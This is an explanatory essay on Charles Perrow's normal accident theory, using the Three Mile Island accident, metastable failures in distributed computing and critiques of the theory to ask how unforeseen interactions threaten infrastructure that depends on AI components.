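# Normal accident theory and unforeseen interactions in AI-dependent infrastructure

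## Three Mile Island and the idea of a system accident

Normal accident theory is an account, from the sociology of organizations, of why some technologies suffer serious accidents that no single fault explains. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, and set it out in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He argues that in certain systems small failures will eventually combine in ways nobody planned for, faster than anyone can work out what is happening. In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001), he counts nuclear plants, aircraft, chemical plants, hospitals and banking among such systems. The theory bears on AI now because operators are giving AI components a part in running such systems, and because some services now stop working whenever an AI service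 does.

### What happened at the plant

The reactor that failed, the second of two on the site, had two separate loops of water. Water in the first loop picked up heat from the reactor core, under enough pressure (normally 2,155 pounds per square inch) to keep it from boiling. In the steam generators, it heated the water in the second loop, called feedwater, which boiled into steam that drove a turbine. A large tank called the pressurizer held water with a cushion of steam above it to keep the first loop at the right pressure. A relief valve on top of the tank opened if the pressure climbed too high. Most importantly, the core had to stay under water even after a shutdown, because radioactive decay continues to produce heat, at first about 6 percent as much as fission had produced.

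The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, in *The Need For Change* (1979), reconstructed the morning almost minute by minute, and the local watchdog group TMIA reprints the Commission's text as *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*. The main steps were these:

1. At 36 seconds past 4 a.m. on March 28, with the unit at 97 percent power, the feedwater pumps stopped. Water had probably leaked into the air lines that worked the valves of a purifying unit, as it had at least twice before. The turbine shut itself down within two seconds.
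2. With no feedwater to carry heat away, pressure in the first loop rose and the relief valve opened. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended fission. Up to this point the plant was doing what its designers intended.
3. Three emergency feedwater pumps started by themselves, and an operator noted that they were running. But a valve stood closed on each of the two emergency lines, so no water got through, and the steam generators boiled dry in under two minutes. Two lights on the panel showed the closed valves. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other.
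4. Thirteen seconds in, the pressure had dropped far enough for the relief valve to close. It stuck open instead, and coolant poured out through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.
5. A light on the panel showed that the electric power that opened the relief valve had gone off. The operators took this to mean that the valve had shut.
6. Two minutes in, as pressure kept falling, two emergency cooling pumps came on automatically and began to push about 1,000 gallons a minute into the system. The water level in the pressurizer was rising all the same. About two and a half minutes later an operator, Edward Frederick, switched one pump off and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.
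7. Water in the reactor then began to turn to steam. The steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, whose level rose further, and the operators responded by draining more water off. Shortly after 5 a.m. the four main coolant pumps started to shake violently, since they were now pumping steam as well as water, and the crew switched them off in pairs. By 6:15 the top of the core was uncovered.

At 6:22 the crew closed a backup valve beneath the stuck one. The Commission never settled who thought of it. Frederick testified once that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it, and another time that he and his colleagues could think of nothing else to try. Even then, almost an hour passed before anyone turned the emergency cooling back on.

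More than half the core melted, and removing the fuel took years. The Commission put the direct cost at one to two billion dollars. Most of the radiation stayed inside the plant, and the Commission judged severe, short-lived mental stress to be the most serious health effect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the roughly two million people in the area received an average of about 1 millirem above background, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray.

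### Small faults and sensible mistakes

None of these faults was grave by itself. The plant's automatic systems could handle a loss of feedwater, and they began to. Operator Craig Faust found the closed emergency valves and opened them after eight minutes, and the Commission concluded that the delay had no significant effect on the outcome. It did, however, take up the operators' attention while the leak continued elsewhere.

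*Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981) describes how the same kind of relief valve had already failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977. There too the operators saw the pressurizer level rising and cut back the emergency cooling. But Davis-Besse was running at about nine percent of capacity, and the crew soon found the faulty valve and bypassed it before the core was damaged. The decision to throttle the pumps at Three Mile Island would have been reasonable if the system had really been full. The Commission judged that the event would have been a minor inconvenience to the utility if the valve had closed, if the crew had noticed it was open and shut the backup, or if they had left the emergency pumps running.

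The plant had no instrument to show whether water covered the core. The NRC explains that nobody had seen a need for one because the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation. The staff relied instead on the water level in the pressurizer, which is a good guide as long as the system is closed. With a hole at the top of the pressurizer and steam forming in the core, that level rose while the system was losing water. The crew had been trained to prevent the system from "going solid", or filling up completely, because without its cushion of steam the pressure becomes hard to control and equipment may break. When they saw the level rising, they responded as they had been trained to.

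The pipe leading away from the relief valve was hot, which should have suggested an open valve, but it usually ran hot because of a slight leak, and shift supervisor William Zewe thought the extra heat came from the valve having opened briefly. More than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. Faust later told the Commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." George Kunder, a technical superintendent who arrived at about 4:45, said he had never seen a high pressurizer level together with low pressure.

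The operators, or at least their preparation, still bear some of the blame. The Commission thought that falling pressure at a constant temperature should have made it clear to them that they were losing coolant. One emergency procedure gave 200°F in the drain pipe as the sign of an open valve, and recorded temperatures reached 285°F. The Commission blamed inadequate training and confusing procedures more than the four men on shift. It also found that an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor system, had written a memorandum 13 months before the accident urging clear instructions against turning off emergency cooling too soon, but no new instructions followed.

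### Two kinds of accident

Two months after the accident, Babcock & Wilcox held a press conference. According to Perrow, the company argued that one piece of equipment had failed, that the plant had a planned remedy, and that the operators had not followed the correct procedures. By that account, Three Mile Island was what Perrow then called a "discrete" accident and later called a component failure accident, in which one or more parts fail and the consequences follow a sequence that the designers had anticipated. Such accidents are by far the more common kind. Perrow's example in *Accidents, Normal* is a dam that gives way, where people may be unable to stop the flood but understand what is happening.

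Perrow, who had prepared a paper for the Commission on the organizational side of the accident, thought the company's description was wrong. He classed Three Mile Island instead as a system accident, in which several failures "interact in ways that could not be anticipated by designers, procedures, or training". He counts four failures at Three Mile Island, presumably the lost feedwater, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. Three of them had happened before, and he says the staff would have handled any of the four easily if it had occurred alone.

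Perrow's early article gives four signs of a system accident. Warning signals make sense only in retrospect. Several pieces of design or equipment fail, since nothing is perfect. Operators make some error, which often doesn't count as an error until investigators have understood the accident. The failures also have what Perrow calls "negative synergy", meaning that together they do far more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.

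Perrow also gave an everyday example, which Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* retells. Someone due at a job interview breaks the coffee pot that morning and then gets locked out without the car keys. A neighbour would lend a car, but its generator has failed, and the bus drivers are on strike. Each problem has an obvious workaround, but the workarounds fail together and the person misses the interview. In Perrow's view, the cause lies in how the pieces depended on one another rather than in any single failure.

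Perrow classifies an accident by whether anyone had anticipated the interaction that caused it, not by how many people died. He does not count the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Chernobyl reactor accident, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill or the gas leak at Bhopal in India as true system accidents, because designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes in all of them. Bhopal killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people by his figures, whereas Three Mile Island, his model case of a system accident, had no detectable effect on anyone's physical health.

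The remedy for an accident depends on its class. After a component failure, the owner can replace the valve, retrain the crew and keep running a somewhat safer plant. If the accident came from the way parts interacted, the same repairs may prevent it from happening again but leave the plant vulnerable to other interactions. Perrow suspected that owners prefer to blame component failure because that diagnosis lets them avoid asking whether to run the system at all.

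By "normal", Perrow means that the possibility of such accidents is "an inescapable part of the system", so that better training and better parts can make them less likely but cannot rule them out. Many readers have taken the word to mean "frequent", but *Accidents, Normal* allows that these accidents may be quite rare. In his theory, this possibility is inescapable in systems that have both interactive complexity (their parts can affect one another in unplanned or hidden ways) and tight coupling (there is no slack in which to step in). Perrow was less cautious about numbers in 1981, when he expected about sixteen more serious accidents or near-accidents at American nuclear plants within five years, but the meaning of "normal" does not depend on that forecast.

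The President's Commission also called an accident like Three Mile Island "eventually inevitable", but only given the poor training, unclear procedures and badly designed control room it had found, all of which people could fix. Perrow's claim is stronger. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* (2026) rejects it as "overly pessimistic", and other critics doubt that Three Mile Island was a system accident.

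### Some further terms, and what makes a service AI-dependent

A *latent defect* is a fault that has no effect until particular conditions occur together. The closed feedwater valves may have been one. Staff had shut them two days earlier for a routine test and may have forgotten to reopen them, which the Commission considered one of three likely explanations. If so, the plant ran normally for two days with its emergency supply cut off, and only an inspection or an emergency would have revealed the fault.

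*Redundancy* means having more than one way to do the same job, so that a spare can take over when a part fails. It protects well against independent failures but poorly against a *common-cause failure*, in which several supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason. Two emergency lines are no better than one if the same test closes both. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), give the example of *Challenger*, whose rocket joints had a second rubber seal, an O-ring, behind the first. When the first seal failed, it led the second to fail too. Confidence in the spare had also helped persuade officials that a launch in cold weather was safe.

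In a *cascade*, each failure adds load or error to other parts and makes them fail too. The usual example is an electricity grid, where the current from a failed line shifts to neighbouring lines and may overload them.

A *threat model*, a term from computer security, describes what might go wrong or who might attack. It is often an *enumerated threat model*, a written list of named harms or pathways that engineers design and test their defences against. Nuclear regulators had something similar: they had asked what the worst equipment failure would be, and they carefully studied the break of a very large cooling pipe. The President's Commission found that this had led to the attitude that smaller accidents needed less analysis. The accident at Three Mile Island was a small leak. Small leaks develop slowly and leave much of the response to the operators, whereas a large break requires a response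 so fast that only machines can provide it.

The Commission also found that applicants for a licence did not have to analyse what happens when two components fail independently. One of its members, the nuclear engineer Thomas Pigford, objected that this misread the rule. He said applicants had to assume at least three failures: an initial failure, the loss of either the internal or the external power supply, and the failure of whichever single active component would make matters worst. He seems to have been right about the wording. But he also concluded that the safety analyses had left out poor training and inadequate procedures, and what these could lead to if the relief valve stuck open. Analysts can assume several equipment failures and still overlook the possibility that a crew will turn off the cooling for good reasons.

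An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as software, accounts or networks. For example, an agent told to keep a storeroom full might read the stock list, log in to a supplier's website and place the order, whereas a simpler program would only report that supplies were low.

Infrastructure is *AI-dependent* if an AI component makes or shapes its operating decisions, or if the infrastructure stops working when an AI service stops. A city's traffic lights meet the first condition if a model reads the street cameras and decides how long each light stays green. A medical clinic's booking system meets the second if its only way of answering the phone is an assistant that runs on another company's language model. If that company has an outage, patients cannot book, even if doctors and rooms are available.

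## Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow identifies dangerous systems by two properties. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in ways that are unplanned, hidden or not quickly understood. Tight coupling is a lack of slack, so that a change in one part reaches others before anyone can step in. A disturbance in a system with both properties is hard to understand and hard to stop. Even a system with thousands of parts counts as simple, or "linear" in Perrow's terms, if each part affects only the next one in line.

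### Perrow's marks of each

*Accidents, Normal* lists eight features of a complex system and pairs each with its opposite. Several concern the layout. Parts stand close together, so a leak or fire in one can damage an unrelated part. Some parts serve several purposes (Perrow calls these common-mode connections), so the failure of one affects everything that relies on it. Subsystems are also interconnected. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier or later one, so a fault in one stage can appear as a wrong temperature in another. On an assembly line, by contrast, a failure in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with a failure near the end.

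The remaining features of interactively complex systems have more to do with control and knowledge. In feedback loops, an effect alters its own cause. Controls interact, so an operator who adjusts one thing also changes another. Information is indirect, so staff have to infer what is happening from some other measurement. At Three Mile Island, for example, the crew judged the water over the core from the level in the pressurizer. People understand the process only partly, and they have few substitutes for its materials or equipment.

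Perrow's criteria for tight coupling describe what people can do once something has gone wrong. In a tightly coupled system, people can't delay the process or reorder its steps, and only one method will reach the goal. They have little spare material, equipment or staff. A reactor core fits this description well because it keeps producing heat after a shutdown, even if operators haven't worked out where the cooling water is going.

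Tightly coupled systems have only the buffers and spares that their designers built in. In a loosely coupled system, people can often find a substitute that nobody planned. If a lecturer falls ill, a university can ask a colleague to take the class, postpone it or change the order of the course. The emergency pumps at Three Mile Island were a designed buffer, and once the crew had throttled them, nothing else at hand could replace them.

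Perrow draws the two properties as the axes of a chart and places whole industries on it. The table gives some of his examples.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Rail transport, dams | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, research firms |

Tight coupling alone doesn't produce a system accident. Failures in a dam spread, but people can easily understand them. A train can't steer around an obstruction, but its driver will have no trouble understanding the problem. A university has many unexpected interactions and even values them, and it has time to absorb the bad ones. In ordinary manufacturing, a stopped machine is easy to understand and work around. Only nuclear plants and the other systems in the upper-right quadrant combine unexpected interactions with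 no time to deal with them.

A system's position on Perrow's chart can change. He notes that air traffic control became less tightly coupled when separation rules and narrow routes put more room between aircraft, and that the jet engine is more linear than the piston engine it replaced. By 2001 he had also named global financial markets and software failures as possible additions to the risky systems. Where AI systems belong on the chart is a similar question.

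The two axes are less independent than the chart suggests, since a shortage of substitutes appears on both of Perrow's lists. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that tight coupling itself leads to interactive complexity, because a part with many tight links can disturb many others. If they are right, the quarter of the chart for tightly coupled, linear systems holds only those whose tight links form a simple pattern.

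### Ten servers and one load

Servers that share a load are a simple example of tight coupling. Suppose ten servers share 850 units of work, and each fails if it has to carry more than 100. With all ten running, each carries 85. If one fails, the other nine carry about 94 each, and users notice nothing. If two fail, the remaining eight have to carry about 106 each, so they fail too. If one of the eight fails slightly before the others, the load on the remaining seven rises to about 121 each.

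In general, a pool of *n* servers with capacity *c* survives the loss of *k* servers under a load *L* only if *L*/(*n* − *k*) is at most *c*. Here *k* can be at most 1.5, so the pool can lose only one server. At a load of 750 it could lose two, and at 950 it could lose none. The first failure therefore uses up most of the slack without visible harm, and an operator who checks only whether the service is working can't tell whether the pool can lose another server.

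Restarting the pool is harder than keeping it running. The servers handled 850 units without difficulty before the failure, but a single server that came back would receive all 850 and fail again immediately. Operators have to either bring back at least nine servers together or reject most of the work until enough are running.

None of this involves interactive complexity, because anyone who knows the three numbers can predict the collapse. The pool therefore belongs on the chart beside the dam, and engineers can limit the damage in advance, for example by splitting the pool into separate groups. Interactive complexity would arise if two of the servers also depended on shared software that everyone had forgotten. The operators would then believe they were protected against any single failure, when the failure of that software alone could bring down the whole service.

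### Failures that outlast their cause

Large online services run on distributed systems, in which many computers cooperate over a network. These services sometimes stay down after the original problem has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) grouped a range of such cases as "metastable failures" and gave them a single explanation. Engineers had been calling them retry storms, death spirals, persistent congestion or cascading failures, depending on what each looked like.

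*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes three states a system can be in. In the stable state, it has enough spare capacity to recover from a temporary overload by itself. In the vulnerable state, it handles its ordinary load well, but a large or long enough disturbance can tip it into the third state, metastable failure, where it is permanently overloaded and gets hardly any useful work done. A sustaining effect, a process that the overload triggers and that then maintains the overload, keeps the system there even after the original trigger is removed.

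The most common sustaining effect is the retry. A program that gets no answer to a request usually sends it again, which is sensible if the first one was lost. Huang and colleagues give an example in their conference slides. A service that can handle 1,000 requests a second is receiving 700 when a background task cuts its capacity to 600. Requests go unanswered, programs send them again, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the background task ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400, so the retries continue.

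Operators often choose to run in the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. Huang and colleagues explain that a database that can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache, a fast store of recent answers, handles 90 percent of them. But if the cache fails, the database receives ten times the requests it can answer, and since a cache generally refills from the database's answers, it may stay empty. In *It Is OK to Be Metastable*, Charapko (2024) argues that avoiding the vulnerable state is sometimes impossible and otherwise expensive. Perrow makes a similar point about Canadian nuclear reactors, which are reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient.

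Huang and colleagues went through hundreds of public incident reports to find out how common these failures are. They identified 21 metastable failures, including four each at Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and added an inside account of another at Twitter. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over about a decade were metastable failures. One of these, in December 2021, lasted more than nine hours. An increase in capacity triggered a latent software bug that caused a surge in load, and retries kept the surge going. The longest failure in the collection, at IBM, lasted more than three days.

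Retries sustained more than half of the 21 cases. Around 45 percent began with engineers' errors or existing bugs, about 35 percent involved a spike in load, and 45 percent had more than one trigger. Two cases roughly followed the pattern of the ten servers, which the researchers call cascading overload. One of these, combined with a configuration change, disrupted Gmail, Google Drive and other services for about four hours in March 2019. In over 55 percent of the 21 cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly, for instance by turning requests away.

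These figures are limited because the researchers selected incidents by looking for signs of metastability, often in reports with few technical details, and they mark several as only plausible cases. They also drew on companies that publish such reports. The 4 in 15 figure is the most reliable because the total is known, but it covers only one company.

In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that overload is a symptom, and that the fault lies in how parts that are each stable alone can destabilize one another. They simulated a server that could answer 35 requests per step, with clients that sent 30 new requests per step and repeated any request left unanswered for four steps. The system recovered after a small surge, but after a larger one the backlog grew without limit, even though clients had gone back to sending 30 new requests per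 step.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues explain that the server was spending its time on repeats of requests it had already answered. New requests therefore waited longer, and clients repeated those too. The clients and the server each behaved reasonably, but the loop between them caused harm. The usual remedy is to turn traffic away, but here the server could avoid the problem by answering original requests before repeats. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also report an incident on a large gaming platform where the number of active servers kept rising and falling, which an account based on overload would not have covered.

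This evidence supports part of Perrow's theory. He lists feedback loops among the marks of interactive complexity, and engineers have shown in working systems and in simulations that such a loop can turn a brief disturbance into a lasting failure. But not every metastable failure is a system accident. Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, praises the work of Bronson and colleagues but thinks they overstate its novelty, since control engineering, health care and operations research have long known problems of this kind. A retry storm in 2026 is less of a surprise than the first one was. It qualifies as a system accident only if the people responsible had not anticipated that their system contained the loop, and public incident reports rarely show whether they had. Bronson and colleagues leave protection against *unknown* metastable failures as an open problem, and those failures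 are the closest to what Perrow had in mind.

### Placing a system on the chart before it fails

The chart can warn people only if they can place a system on it without knowing its accident record. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins doubts that they can. In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), he objects that Perrow's concepts are so poorly defined that it is unclear which accidents the theory covers. According to Sammarco's *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (2005), he also complained that there were no criteria for measuring complexity and coupling. Hopkins also argues that the theory applies to very few accidents, is wrong in some crucial respects and has little to offer policy. He thinks attempts to expand it with ideas about power and group interests replace it with a different theory. In a later article, *Issues in safety science*,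 he still lists it among the field's problematic theories.

Vague terms invite circular reasoning. In a footnote to his chart, which Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow conceded that he may have inferred the position of some systems from a rough idea of how often they had system accidents. For example, a researcher who believes that air traffic control has few accidents might conclude that it can't be very complex or tightly coupled, and then look for evidence. Perrow wrote that "there is no way to avoid this possible circularity" because the scheme grew out of studying many systems. As a remedy, he proposed that other researchers examine systems he had left out, define the concepts more rigorously and try different placements of the systems already on the chart.

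Leveson and colleagues think it is a mistake to classify whole industries at all. Perrow classes space missions as tightly coupled, but they say spacecraft designers use conservative, loosely coupled designs. Nuclear plants can also differ in complexity even though they all rely on nuclear reactions. Leveson and colleagues would measure each system's design directly and separate several types of coupling that Perrow treats as one, such as coupling in time and coupling through shared data. This seems right, and Perrow's own comparison of Canadian and American reactors supports it.

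Their other argument, from accident rates, is weaker. They note that aircraft and nuclear weapons have very good safety records even though Perrow classes them as complex and tightly coupled, while mining and manufacturing have bad ones. But Perrow predicts where *system* accidents will happen, and he says that mines and factories mostly suffer component failures. They also cite accidents at chemical plants as evidence against his placing of manufacturing, but his chart lists chemical plants separately, among the complex and tightly coupled systems. Counting only system accidents makes the theory hard to test, though, because someone must first identify them, and that depends on what the designers could have anticipated, which is at least as hard to judge as complexity.

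### Was Three Mile Island a system accident at all?

In *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?* (2001), Hopkins concludes that Three Mile Island, Perrow's model case, was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense and that management failures, particularly failures to pass on information, readily explain it. He argues that theories of management failure already account for a wide variety of disasters, whereas Perrow's theory seems to fit few cases besides this one. He also suggests that Perrow wanted to avoid blaming front-line operators, and points out that blaming management does this equally well.

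Much of the record supports his argument, including the earlier valve failure at Davis-Besse and the memorandum that followed it. It is hard to maintain that nobody could have anticipated the interaction when an engineer at the supplier had already warned of its most dangerous step.

In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow grants that people at all levels of the company don't seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, but he finds it more alarming that an accident may have been inevitable eventually even if they had. He also points out that investigators arrive after an accident, find conditions such as unread memoranda and unclear procedures, and blame them. Those conditions may be common in plants that never melt down, but nobody investigates plants that had them and no accident, so nobody knows whether some other, unrecognized condition made the difference.

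The point about method is a good one and applies to much accident research, but it doesn't make Three Mile Island a good example. Perrow excludes Bhopal and *Challenger* because they involved avoidable mistakes, and he describes the typical system accident as one in which "no one did anything seriously wrong". If mishandled warnings count as serious mistakes, Three Mile Island doesn't meet that description. Otherwise, he needs to explain how the mistakes in the other cases were different in kind. The operators' confusion was real and fits his account, but the organization around them had been given the means to prevent it. The argument about method also works against his theory, because a few well-chosen accidents can't show that complex plants have more accidents than simple ones. Showing that requires comparing many plants, including those that had no accidents.

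### Attempts to measure the dimensions

Frederick Wolf of Pacific Lutheran University made the best-known attempt to test normal accident theory, using statistics, in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). Refineries suit such a test because they do roughly the same job with similar hazards but differ a good deal in design.

Sammarco describes Wolf's index of complexity, which treats a refinery as a set of processing units, the pipes that link them, and the nodes where pipes and units connect and where staff monitor or control variables such as flow, pressure and temperature. Wolf used the number of each, along with knowledge of the refining process, to estimate the maximum number of states the whole plant could be in. This number grows quickly as parts are added. Ten valves that can each be open or shut allow 1,024 combinations.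 Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions.

Coupling was harder to measure, so Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, used financial resources to study it. He compared the resources available to each of 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997 with how often it accidentally released hazardous substances. The relationship was statistically significant (p = .01), meaning that if resources made no difference, a link at least that strong would appear by chance in about one sample in a hundred. He concluded that tight coupling may come from managers' budget cuts as well as from the physical process.

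This evidence avoids the circularity that worried Perrow, because the measure of complexity comes from the plant's layout and not from its accidents. But it supports less than the word "validated" suggests. A count of releases includes component failures as well as system accidents, and Perrow's distinctive claim is only about system accidents. Any such test also has to rule out size as an explanation, since a plant with more units and pipes has more places to leak. The result on resources fits Hopkins's view about as well as Perrow's, because a refinery that is short of money has less slack but may also neglect maintenance, training and information sharing. Sammarco adds that the index works only for refineries and that Wolf tested it against a narrow range of accidents.

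Sammarco, who worked on mining safety at a US government laboratory, tried to measure a computer system's complexity from its written requirements, before the system was built. He knew of no other attempt at the time. He drew the requirements as a graph in which arrows show which variables depend on which, then counted features that correspond to some of Perrow's marks of complexity. For example, the number of independent paths through the graph stands for interconnection. A simple chain has one path, and one of his small branching examples has five. The number of arrows leaving a point stands for common-mode connections.

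He then had 32 people operate a more complex and a less complex version of a simulated lighting control system, with half starting on each, and asked how predictable, observable and usable they found it. They rated the more complex version worse on all three, and 5 of the 15 measures taken from the graphs correlated with their answers. This modest result, from a small system that could not hurt anyone, shows that some structural measures track how confusing a system is to its users. He didn't test whether those measures predict accidents, and the graph features he chose did not include coupling.

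Engineers who study metastable failures have made more progress on coupling. Huang and colleagues treat vulnerability as a matter of degree, depending on the system's load and capacity and on the size and length of the disturbance. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models of queues with simulations to predict the conditions that make a service vulnerable. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) offers a simpler model that predicts whether a system has metastable states at all. This work is close to the direct measurement of designs that Leveson and colleagues asked for.

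Better definitions won't let these methods capture interactive complexity, because they all count or simulate the connections in a description of the system. The interactions that matter most to Perrow are missing from that description, either because nobody knew about them or because the person who knew never told the person drawing the diagram. A count of the connections at Three Mile Island would have included the path by which water got into the air lines only if somebody had drawn it.

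## The argument that such accidents cannot be prevented

Perrow's critics would have little to object to if he had claimed only that complex, tightly coupled systems are hard to run safely. He claims that such systems will have system accidents however good their staff and equipment are. His argument comes down to five premises:

1. Some interactions between failures escape the designers, because nobody can think through every combination of small faults in a large system.
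2. Operators can't diagnose these interactions in time, because they have never met them before.
3. Tight coupling removes the chance of recovery, since the trouble spreads while operators are still working out what it is.
4. Added safety devices add complexity, so they bring in new interactions while guarding against old ones.
5. Staff in a complex system need the discretion to act on what they find, but a tightly coupled system needs central command. No organization can fully have both.

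In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow concludes that society should abandon, sharply scale back or completely redesign systems in which one accident could kill hundreds of people or contaminate a large area. He was blunter in 1981, when he wrote that "the complexity of systems outruns all controls".

### Two senses of "inevitable"

Any accident rate above zero makes an accident almost certain if enough systems run for long enough. Suppose that each system of some type has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a system accident in any year. If 400 of them run for ten years, the chance of at least one accident is 1 minus 0.999 to the power of 4,000, or about 98 percent. The same arithmetic applies to lifts and footbridges, and it doesn't depend on any theory of complexity. Safety work can still make an accident much less likely. If engineers cut the rate to 1 in 10,000, the chance of an accident over the same period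 falls to 33 percent, and at 1 in 100,000 it is about 4 percent.

Perrow's stronger claim is that safety measures cannot make accidents rare enough, because they miss interactions that nobody has foreseen and create new ones. The acceptable rate depends on how much damage an accident could do, so a rate that is fine for a bakery might be intolerable for a reactor near a city. Only the stronger claim gives a reason to abandon a particular technology, since the arithmetic alone applies to every technology.

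Perrow sometimes treats inevitability as a claim about how often such accidents happen and sometimes does not. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, he insists that "inevitable" is "not a statement of frequency" and compares such accidents to death, which is normal although each of us dies only once. But in 1981 he forecast about sixteen more accidents or near-accidents at American nuclear plants over what he counted as 400 plant-years, or one every 25 plant-years. At that rate, a plant that ran for forty years would have about an 80 percent chance of at least one accident or near-accident.

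The difference affects whether anyone could prove him wrong. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that no past record without a normal accident excludes a future one, so no evidence can refute the weak claim. Evidence can count against the stronger claim, because a clean record limits how high the accident rate can plausibly be. If the true rate were at least one accident per 1,300 system-years, the chance of 4,000 system-years without one would be at most about 5 percent. To use such a test, though, the two sides would have to agree on what rate is low enough and which accidents count as system accidents, and so far they have agreed on neither.

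Even an inevitable accident does not have to become a catastrophe. *Accidents, Normal* reports that after the Bhopal disaster the US government counted 17 releases in 20 years at American plants with the same catastrophic potential. None caused a comparable disaster, because other conditions were missing, such as the right wind or an unwarned population nearby. Perrow thinks this good luck may be one reason people in power keep building risky systems. The lack of a disaster is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if each release had a 1 in 6 chance of becoming one, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that none of the 17 did.

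### Interactions that nobody planned

One of Perrow's best examples of an interaction the designers didn't foresee is the oil tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a submerged wreck in the Mississippi near New Orleans. Some charts showed the wreck in the wrong place, and the depth they gave was too great for a season when the river was low. The wreck cut the hull exactly where a cargo tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped in, grew thinner in the heat, leaked past the packing around a shaft into the engine room, evaporated there and exploded. The crew, who perhaps didn't realize that oil was burning, sprayed water on the fire and spread it. Later, when a trained fire crew opened a door, three small, nearly empty gas tanks behind it were bursting in the heat. The fire crew took the explosions to mean that that part of the ship was full of explosive gas, so they shut the door and gave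 up on saving it.

Perrow doubts that a rule about storing empty tanks elsewhere would have made the ship much safer, since nobody knows where the next fire will be. He is surely right that no designer would have foreseen this sequence. But Dulac and colleagues reply that engineers can prevent whole classes of accident without predicting every scenario, and can limit the harm from accidents they failed to predict. A ship carries lifeboats although nobody has listed all the ways it might sink. On the tanker, a tighter seal around the shaft would have kept oil out of the engine room no matter what had made the hole in the tank. Accidents like this are therefore inevitable only if designers can guard against nothing but the sequences they foresee.

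In other cases somebody foresaw the sequence. Perrow's 1981 article describes a report by an engineer named Michelson at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power producer that was thinking of buying a reactor like the ones at Three Mile Island. Michelson closely anticipated the crew's mistake with the emergency cooling. The NRC had his report by November 1977. Babcock & Wilcox received it in April 1978 and replied nine months later, two months before the accident, that it had already considered these matters.

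Perrow answers that a correct warning looks much like all the others until the accident has happened. American utilities were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports a year on events that might affect safety, and the agency had no reasonable system for analysing them. This is a fair point about organizations, but it changes the premise from the claim that nobody can foresee an interaction to the claim that nobody can act on everything that somebody has foreseen. An organization can get better at sorting warnings, so the second claim gives less support to the conclusion that such accidents are inevitable.

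*Machine Failing*, an article on software in military accidents, gives an even clearer example. Near the end of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The longer the battery's computer ran, the less precise its tracking became. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect soldiers to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The Patriot was complex and tightly coupled, but its failure was not a system accident in Perrow's sense.

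Perrow argues that people cannot understand the interactions for some critical period, partly because they can't see them and partly because they don't believe what they see. During the accident at Three Mile Island, the instruments recorded a sudden spike in the reactor's pressure. An operator later testified that "we kind of wrote it off" as a possible instrument fault, which was reasonable because other instruments were faulty. One member of the President's Commission noted that the crew had to decide whether to cut back the emergency cooling before they could know that doing so was wrong.

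Some crews do work out what is happening in time, as the one at Davis-Besse did. In November 1979, screens in the American early warning system showed a massive Soviet attack. *Machine Failing* attributes the alert to an unlucky coincidence, in which data from a training tape entered the system during a momentary circuit failure at a ground station. The United States began preparing to retaliate but launched nothing. Perrow himself suggests that such alerts may be less dangerous than they sound because the staff deal with so many false alarms, from atmospheric disturbances to flocks of birds, that they have probably worked out their responses quite well. Whether operators understand a failure in time therefore depends a good deal on how often they have practised with something similar, so the premise can't apply equally to every complex system.

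Recovery is also possible more often than the argument assumes. Perrow writes that in a tightly coupled system recovery from the initial disturbance "is not possible", at least for some time. But at Three Mile Island roughly two hours passed before the top of the core was uncovered, and the crew could have stopped the leak at any point in that time if they had diagnosed it. Staff later kept the coolant circulating with two pumps not designed to cool the core. One failed fairly quickly, but the other ran for days, until natural circulation took over.

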